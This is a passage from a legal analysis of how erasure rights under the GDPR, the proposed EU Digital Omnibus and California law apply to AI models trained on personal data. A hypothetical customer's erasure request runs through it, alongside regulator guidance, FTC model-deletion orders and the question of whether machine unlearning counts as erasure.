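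The second case is manageable because the developer has a list of customers. When the weights are public, the developer can't meet the duty in practice, because it usually doesn't know who has copies or what they have made from them. Grasshoff and colleagues note that people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times. Many of those downloads must be repeats, but a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, so replacing even a million copies would mean sending 16 million gigabytes. A developer could reasonably call that disproportionate for one person's request. It could post a notice on the download page instead, but users who already have the model have little reason to return to it.

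A public notice can also harm the person it is meant to help, since naming Marta would reveal to strangers that she wanted something removed. Even if the developer publishes a corrected model without naming her, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and may be able to recover the deleted text. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore doubt that large-scale updates are always desirable.

### Records, contracts and updates

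For shared datasets, the CNIL recommends giving recipients access through an interface where possible, especially in the riskiest cases, or at least logging who downloads a copy. It also suggests that the licence require erasures to be passed on. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, a developer may retrain a model periodically, so that one new version covers many requests, and may require customers by contract to use only regularly updated versions.

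For example, if the shop gives a courier company a compressed copy of its assistant, the contract could require the courier to install each new version within 30 days, delete the old one and require the same of anyone it supplies. The shop would also have to record which training file and base model went into each version, and who received it. Without these records, it wouldn't know whom to notify. It could verify that the courier had deleted the old version only if the contract also let it inspect the courier's systems. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after later changes too, because reconnecting one old copy can bring the data back.

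The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod, which displays a family tree of public models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It built the tool because a model made from one whose training data contain personal information is likely to contain that information too, and so is the next (CNIL, *Open source AI project*). The regulator automated the tool's data updates in August 2026 (*AI: the CNIL updates its traceability tool for open-weights AI models*, 2026). A developer could use the tree to find published descendants of its model, but the shop's private assistant would not be on it.

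Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as ordinary software does. They also propose standard procedures for deciding which company in a chain is best placed to make a correction, since the company that receives the request may lack the data or computing power. Neither measure would correct a downloaded model that a user runs offline or with updates switched off. A developer that wants to be able to correct every copy has to plan for this before releasing the weights, because it can't recall them afterwards.

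## What the law requires of a model trained on personal data

If Marta makes a valid erasure request, the shop must delete her message from its training file. The GDPR does not state whether the shop must also change a model already trained on it. That question arises only if the model contains her personal data, which European regulators assess case by case. Suppose the model does contain her data, and the assistant completes her message, including the street and the date, when someone types the first few words.

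Juliussen, Rui and Johansen argue in *Algorithms that forget* (2023) that Article 17 can support a demand for full retraining without the person's data. They note that the article gives controllers little guidance on how to erase data. The shop can therefore choose its method, but the method has to work, and only retraining reliably removes a message's influence from an ordinary neural network. The structure of the GDPR also favours this reading. Cost is not among the exceptions listed in Article 17, and the legislators made an exception for disproportionate effort in the duty to notify recipients of an erasure but not in the duty to erase.

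The French regulator, the CNIL, is more lenient. Under its guidance on people's rights over AI systems, a developer should retrain the model if it still has the training data and the effort is not disproportionate. But the CNIL accepts that cost, impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify a refusal. A developer that cannot reasonably retrain should use other measures, mainly output filters, and must show that these are effective and hard to circumvent.

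The CNIL bases its argument on general principles. The GDPR's preamble states that the right to data protection is not absolute and has to be balanced against other rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. A judge would have to decide whether these principles can add an exception to a list that looks complete. No court seems to have decided this for a trained model, and the CNIL's guidance does not bind the courts.

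### What counts as disproportionate

The shop can repeat the fine-tuning without Marta's message in about an hour on a chip that rents for a few dollars, then spend a day or two testing the new assistant. It could hardly call that disproportionate, so it can't rely on a filter alone under either position, even the CNIL's.

The developer of a large base model has a much better argument against retraining, since one complete training run might cost between $13 million and $430 million. No regulator is likely to demand retraining for one forum post, but the developer can meet many requests with the same run. If 10,000 people ask for erasure, the cost per person falls to between $1,300 and $43,000. If the developer was going to train a new model anyway, the main extra cost is finding the texts and leaving them out. Cost is therefore a better reason to delay than to refuse. The GDPR allows at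 most three months for a reply, but the CNIL is willing to be flexible about how soon a developer corrects the model itself.

The CNIL also considers the benefit to the person, including how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure would cause. A memorised diagnosis counts for more than a trace that no test can detect, so two people whose data went into the same model could get different answers, even though retraining would cost the same for both.

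The developer may also have caused the expense. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. If the shop hadn't kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, it would have to buy or download the base model again, and an authority could reasonably ask why it hadn't planned for erasure. It is harder to fault the developer of a base model in this way, because splitting the training into shards would have made removal cheaper but might have made the model much worse, and Article 25 takes the state of the art and the cost into account.

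When a filter is the fallback, the CNIL would rather it follow general rules against revealing personal data than use a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. General rules also protect people who never made a request, but the filter then has to detect personal data without a list of the people concerned.

### When the controller cannot find the person

A controller can also reply that it doesn't know which data are Marta's. Under Article 11(2), if it can demonstrate that it cannot identify her, it must tell her so where possible. It then need not fulfil her requests for access, correction or erasure unless she supplies extra information that allows it to identify her.

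Marta can tell the shop roughly when she sent her message, and she may still have a copy to give them. The shop can use these details to find the message in the training file, even though the engineers removed her name. It can then test whether the model gives her text a higher probability than comparable texts that were not in its training data, and retrain the model if so.

Even if the test is inconclusive, a controller that can find Marta in the training file can retrain without her, and does not need to find her in the parameters. Article 11 is therefore a weak defence for a controller that can search its file and afford to retrain. It is stronger for a company that has only the model, such as one that downloaded it.

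The controller bears most of the burden of proof. It has to demonstrate that it can't identify the person, that a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and, according to the EDPB, that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In practice, the person still has to start the process. If Marta doesn't know that the shop used support chats for training, she has no reason to send it the text of her message.

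EU governments have considered lightening this burden. A draft of 21 May 2026 from the Council of the EU (2026), the body in which they negotiate laws, would require a controller to show only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request is excessive. The Council's presidency warned in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that a lower burden could affect people's rights and cause more disputes. It also asked governments whether abusive intent, a new ground for refusal, should apply only to access requests. If it applied more widely, controllers could also use it to refuse erasure requests.

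### The proposed rule for special category data

Marta's message raises a second problem because it concerns her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits any processing of special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer that collects billions of web pages will inevitably collect some health data, and it can't ask everyone concerned for consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover the development and operation of AI, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). A controller would have to take three steps:

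1. It takes appropriate technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special category data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its training, testing or validation files, or in the AI system or model, it removes them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it protects the data effectively and without undue delay, so that they are not used to produce outputs, disclosed or otherwise made available to third parties.

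To follow these steps, the developer that trained on Marta's old forum post could leave medical forums out of its collection and run a classifier over the rest. If it later found the post, it would delete the post from the training file. Removing the post from the finished model might require retraining, so the developer would probably go on to the third step. The preamble to the Council's May draft gives the need to re-engineer a model as an example of disproportionate effort.

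The shop would have more trouble. It sells knee braces, so it should expect customers to mention operations, but its engineers removed only names and customer numbers before training, which may not satisfy the first step. Even if it did, the shop could not move on to the third step, because it can remove the message by repeating a short fine-tuning run.

The shop's plans for October might also fail. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that, under the presidency's revised text, the exception would not cover data collected through prompts. If customers have been telling the assistant about their injuries since April, the shop would need another legal basis to train the next version on those details.

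The proposed duty starts when a controller identifies special category data, whether or not anyone has made a request. It does not replace the right to erasure, since the draft text does not treat protecting Marta's data under the third step as an answer to a request under Article 17. The exception might, however, weaken her argument that the shop processed her health data unlawfully, because she could no longer rely merely on the lack of an exception covering the data. She could still object to the processing or argue that the shop no longer needed the data.

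The proposal also creates an odd difference between sensitive and less sensitive data. If a developer can remove neither Marta's diagnosis nor her street address from a model, the new rule would cover the diagnosis but not the address. The address would remain under the ordinary rules, which have no explicit third step. A court might apply the same solution to the address, since it would be strange to treat less sensitive data more strictly, but the text does not require this.

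### A statutory version of "beyond use"

The third step resembles the ICO's 2012 conditions for stored data that an organisation can't delete. The Council's May draft comes closer to them than the Commission's text, because it also bars any further processing of the data:

| | ICO policy, 2012 | Article 9(5), Council draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Any personal data the controller cannot yet delete | Special category data that remain in AI training data or models |
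| Use | None in decisions about people or in ways that affect the person | No further processing, and no use to produce outputs |
| Access by others | None | No disclosure to third parties |
| Security | Appropriate technical and organisational measures | Effective protection, with regular documented checks |
| Later deletion | A commitment to delete as soon as possible | No equivalent commitment |
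| Legal force | A regulator's promise not to take action | Binding, if the EU adopts it |

The missing commitment matters because the effort needed to remove data can stop being disproportionate. A removal that would cost $50 million in one year might cost almost nothing when the developer trains its next model. Under the draft, a developer could argue that it had properly assessed the effort once and could keep protecting the data until it retired the model. The regular checks cover how well the protection works, so they would not necessarily require the developer to reconsider deletion. The proposed article also sets no time limit and gives people no right to be told that a controller has chosen to protect their data instead of removing it.

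The words "used to produce outputs" are ambiguous. On a strict reading, a developer that could not remove Marta's post would have to stop running the model, because the post helped set the parameters behind every reply. On a looser reading, the developer only has to stop her health details from appearing in replies, and a good filter could be enough. The looser reading is more plausible because the drafters wanted the exception to let developers keep running such models, and the strict reading would defeat that purpose. But the looser reading would also make the ICO's first condition much weaker, since the data would remain part of a system in daily use.

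The ban on disclosure raises a separate problem for public models, which people download without the developer's filter. A developer that found memorised health data before publication and could not remove them would seem unable to publish the model lawfully. If it found them afterwards, it could no longer protect the data in copies that people had already downloaded.

### What the Council changed

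In an April note to governments, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. A company could then keep training if a few medical details had slipped through its checks, but it could not use the exception to build a collection of patient records. The May draft put this limit into the article itself. It also changed "remove" to "erase" and would excuse a failure to erase data only if erasure was impossible or required "manifestly" disproportionate effort. Controllers would have to check regularly that their protective measures worked and document the results.

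A further draft in June required erasure "without undue delay" and specified that the impossibility had to be technical. It also moved the sentence on regular checks from the article to the preamble. The presidency explained that the GDPR's general duty of accountability already applied and that a special version might confuse how that duty is interpreted. The change still makes the checks less prominent, because a preamble guides how a law is interpreted but does not by itself impose duties.

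EU governments were due to agree on their position in June but postponed the decision after eight countries, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Czech technology association AAVIT. They adopted their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Under the resulting rule, as described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies may have health and other sensitive data in their training files only incidentally and as a remainder, and must delete any they find. If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

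That summary mentions only technical impossibility as an excuse. If the Council has dropped disproportionate effort as an excuse, developers would face a much stricter rule than the Commission proposed, because retraining a large model is expensive but almost always possible. If the summary just leaves it out, the Council's version is closer to the Commission's.

The Council changed its mind about a broader provision, the Commission's proposed Article 88c, which would recognise that a developer can rely on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data for AI. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases. It does not require consent, but the controller has to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. By June the Council had deleted the article. The presidency argued that singling out one legal basis for one technology would conflict with the GDPR's neutral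 approach and might prejudge the weighing in individual cases. The Council's October position restores the provision as Article 88bis.

Cornelißen reports that Article 88bis keeps the weighing of interests and applies the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This matters to someone like Marta because a successful objection is one of the grounds for erasure. But under the ordinary right to object in Article 21, she has to give reasons relating to her situation, and the controller can still show compelling grounds for continuing. The preamble in the May draft had mentioned an "unconditional" right to object, which would have been easier to use, among the safeguards a developer could offer.

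None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Parliament, Council and Commission will then negotiate a common text. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart, so the final wording could differ from every version so far.

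The proposal is also separate from the amendments to the EU's AI Act that have been in force since July 2026. Those amendments came from the same Omnibus initiative and also deal with special category data, but they cover its use to detect and correct bias. Such processing must be strictly necessary, according to a May 2026 summary of the agreement by the law firm Legance (2026). A developer that deliberately uses data on ethnicity to check a model for bias would rely on those rules. The proposed Article 9(5) concerns data that the developer did not want, and a controller can't rely on it until the EU adopts it.

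### Arguments over the proposal

Supporters say that developers need a workable rule for data they can't fully avoid. Without an exception, a single health detail in a collection of billions of pages could make the processing unlawful, even if the developer had filtered the collection carefully. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the competition and regulation blog Truth on the Market, recommends adopting both Article 88c and the exception for special category data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Irish government, which led the final negotiations in the Council, expects the wider package to lower compliance costs and support innovation.

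Some governments thought the Council had removed too much of this benefit. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained in June that it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI after the changes to Article 9 and the removal of Article 88c. Article 88c returned in October, which answers part of the complaint. Latvia had the opposite concern, objecting in comments published by the Council that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. A hospital that couldn't remove a stray diagnosis from an ordinary database would get no comparable exception.

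The campaign group noyb directs most of its criticism at Article 88bis. It calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use personal data collected over decades for almost anything connected with AI, including data about people who were never their customers. The group's founder, Max Schrems, thinks the largest American companies would benefit most, because they hold the most data. The group also argues that the article's safeguards add nothing, because they already apply to all processing.

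How far this criticism holds depends on how authorities weigh the interests. If they really weigh them case by case, as Cornelißen assumes, the article mostly confirms what many developers already do. If they treat the developer's interest as normally stronger, as noyb fears, an objection would seldom lead to erasure. The group also overstates the agreement among governments. It writes that the Council acted with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's objections were more about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment than about AI training, so noyb may still be right about Germany's attitude to this article.

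In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the first Council draft's removal of several proposals that would have changed the core of the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data. The narrower definition could have mattered a great deal for models, because a company that can't identify anyone from a model's parameters might have claimed that, for it, they contain no personal data. But EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, published the same month, warned of "dangerous risks" in what remained.

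The European data protection authorities opposed the package's new definition of personal data in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor thought the definition would "significantly narrow the concept". The authorities' objection to the exception for sensitive data was more limited. The slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* list a request for clarity about which incidental or residual processing the exception would cover. The Council's later changes provide some of that clarity but leave open what "used to produce outputs" means for a model in service.

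### Models trained unlawfully

An authority has stronger powers when the training itself broke the law. If the shop had no valid legal basis for using health details from its support chats, its problem would extend beyond Marta's request, and an authority could act even if no customer complained.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explained that an authority can fine the controller, limit the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If narrower measures won't work, the authority can order the controller to delete the whole dataset or the model. The order has to be proportionate, so an authority should consider whether retraining would solve the problem before ordering a company to delete its model. For the shop, deleting the April assistant and training a new one on a clean file would achieve both.

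The opinion also considers what happens when someone goes on to use the model, and distinguishes three cases:

| Situation | Consequence, according to the EDPB |
|---|---|
| The same company uses a model that still contains personal data | An authority assesses case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful |
| Another company uses a model that still contains personal data | That company should make an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model |
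| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | If the later use involves no personal data, the earlier breach does not affect its lawfulness |

The second case would apply if the shop bought its base model from a developer that had collected data illegally. The shop could not rely on the seller's assurance alone if, for example, an authority had already found a breach. How thorough its check must be depends on the risks, and a small shop can't inspect billions of pages of training data.

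In the third case, if a developer could use unlearning to remove all personal data from an unlawfully trained model, it could keep the model's general abilities. Removing one person's message would not be enough, because the EDPB's test for anonymity applies to the whole model. The developer would remain liable for the original breach. Some critics may still object that it could benefit from what the model learned from the data about language or medicine.

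### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models as well as the data they used to build them. Lawyers often call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes away something a company gained by breaking the law.

| Case | What the FTC alleged or found | What the company had to delete |
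|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It collected Facebook users' data through a quiz app by deceiving them | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Face recognition models built with users' photos or videos |
| WW International, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
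| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used face recognition without reasonable safeguards and wrongly accused customers | The images and any models built from them |

The Everalbum case comes closest to an erasure request. The company had promised to delete people's photos when they deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. It also combined users' photos with other datasets to train face recognition that it sold to businesses. The settlement gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly with the users' data, whether or not the model could reproduce anyone's face. Under the EDPB's approach, a model that no longer contained personal data could be kept.

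These cases don't establish that one person can demand the destruction of a model. The FTC acted against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, or for breaking the children's privacy law, and most agreed to the orders without a court deciding whether the remedy was justified. The models also had fairly narrow uses. An order against a general language model would affect millions of users who had nothing to do with the violation, and the FTC does not seem to have sought one.

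In January 2025, South Korea's data protection authority ordered Alipay to destroy a model built from personal data. The payment company Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay used the data to build the model, which estimated how likely a customer was to have too little money for a payment, and supplied the scores for Apple's payment system. The authority also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won. The model had a single purpose and was built from data that Kakao Pay should never have transferred, so the authority did not have to weigh one person's privacy against a system with many other uses.

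In all these cases, an official body could identify the model and its owner. Such an order would achieve much less against a model with published parameters.

### California's right to deletion

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to have businesses delete their personal information. It applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or have large data operations. A business normally has 45 days to respond, which may be extended by another 45. It must also pass the request to its service providers and, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, to companies it sold or disclosed the information to.

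The right is narrower than Article 17 because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. Marta's support chat would qualify if she lived in California and the shop were large enough, because she wrote it to the shop. Her old forum post probably would not qualify if a developer copied it from someone else's website. It may also count as publicly available information, which the law excludes.

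The exceptions are broader too. A business can keep information it needs to complete a transaction, protect security, repair errors or meet a legal obligation. It can also keep some information for internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. A company might argue that improving a support assistant is such a use. That argument would be hard to make about a health detail that the assistant repeats to other customers, because hardly anyone would expect that.

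California's rule for stored copies is close to the British policy on backups. Its regulations let a business delay deleting data from an archive or backup until it restores that system to active use, or next accesses or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. This exception is a poor fit for a model that customers use every day.

California's definition of personal information covers AI systems that can output such information, but the deletion rules do not specify whether a business must retrain the model, adjust it or filter its replies. They allow a business to delete information, deidentify it or combine it with other people's information so that it no longer relates to an individual. A developer's claim that training had already combined the data in this way would fail for any record that the model can reproduce and would be hard to verify for the rest.

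Since August 2026, data brokers registered in California have also had to process requests from a state website that lets a resident contact all of them at once. This helps with data that companies collected indirectly, which the ordinary right may not cover. A broker can stop selling Marta's details to other developers, but the system does not withdraw models that earlier buyers have trained on them.

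### Whether unlearning is enough

No data protection authority seems to have accepted a particular unlearning method as full compliance with an erasure request, or formally ruled one out. The EDPB lists techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data after training among the measures that can help a developer justify its legitimate interests, but a measure can do this without amounting to erasure. The CNIL tells developers to follow research on these techniques, while the ICO's consultation produced no clear and verifiable evidence that they work.

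Retraining the shop's assistant without Marta's texts would satisfy even the strict reading of Article 17 for the assistant's own training. A certified method might persuade an authority if the developer published its limits and they were tight enough. Approximate unlearning is the hardest case because, although the shop could show that it ran NPO on the right messages and that the assistant no longer answered questions about them, an authority would also want to know whether someone could recover the details by retraining or compressing the model.

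The Omnibus could bring this question before an authority sooner. To use the third step of Article 9(5), a developer would have to explain why it could not erase the data, including whether an unlearning method was available. The developer could not claim that erasure was impossible if such a method worked. If the method only hid the data, the developer would have carried out the protection step, but someone could still demand erasure when the next model made it feasible.
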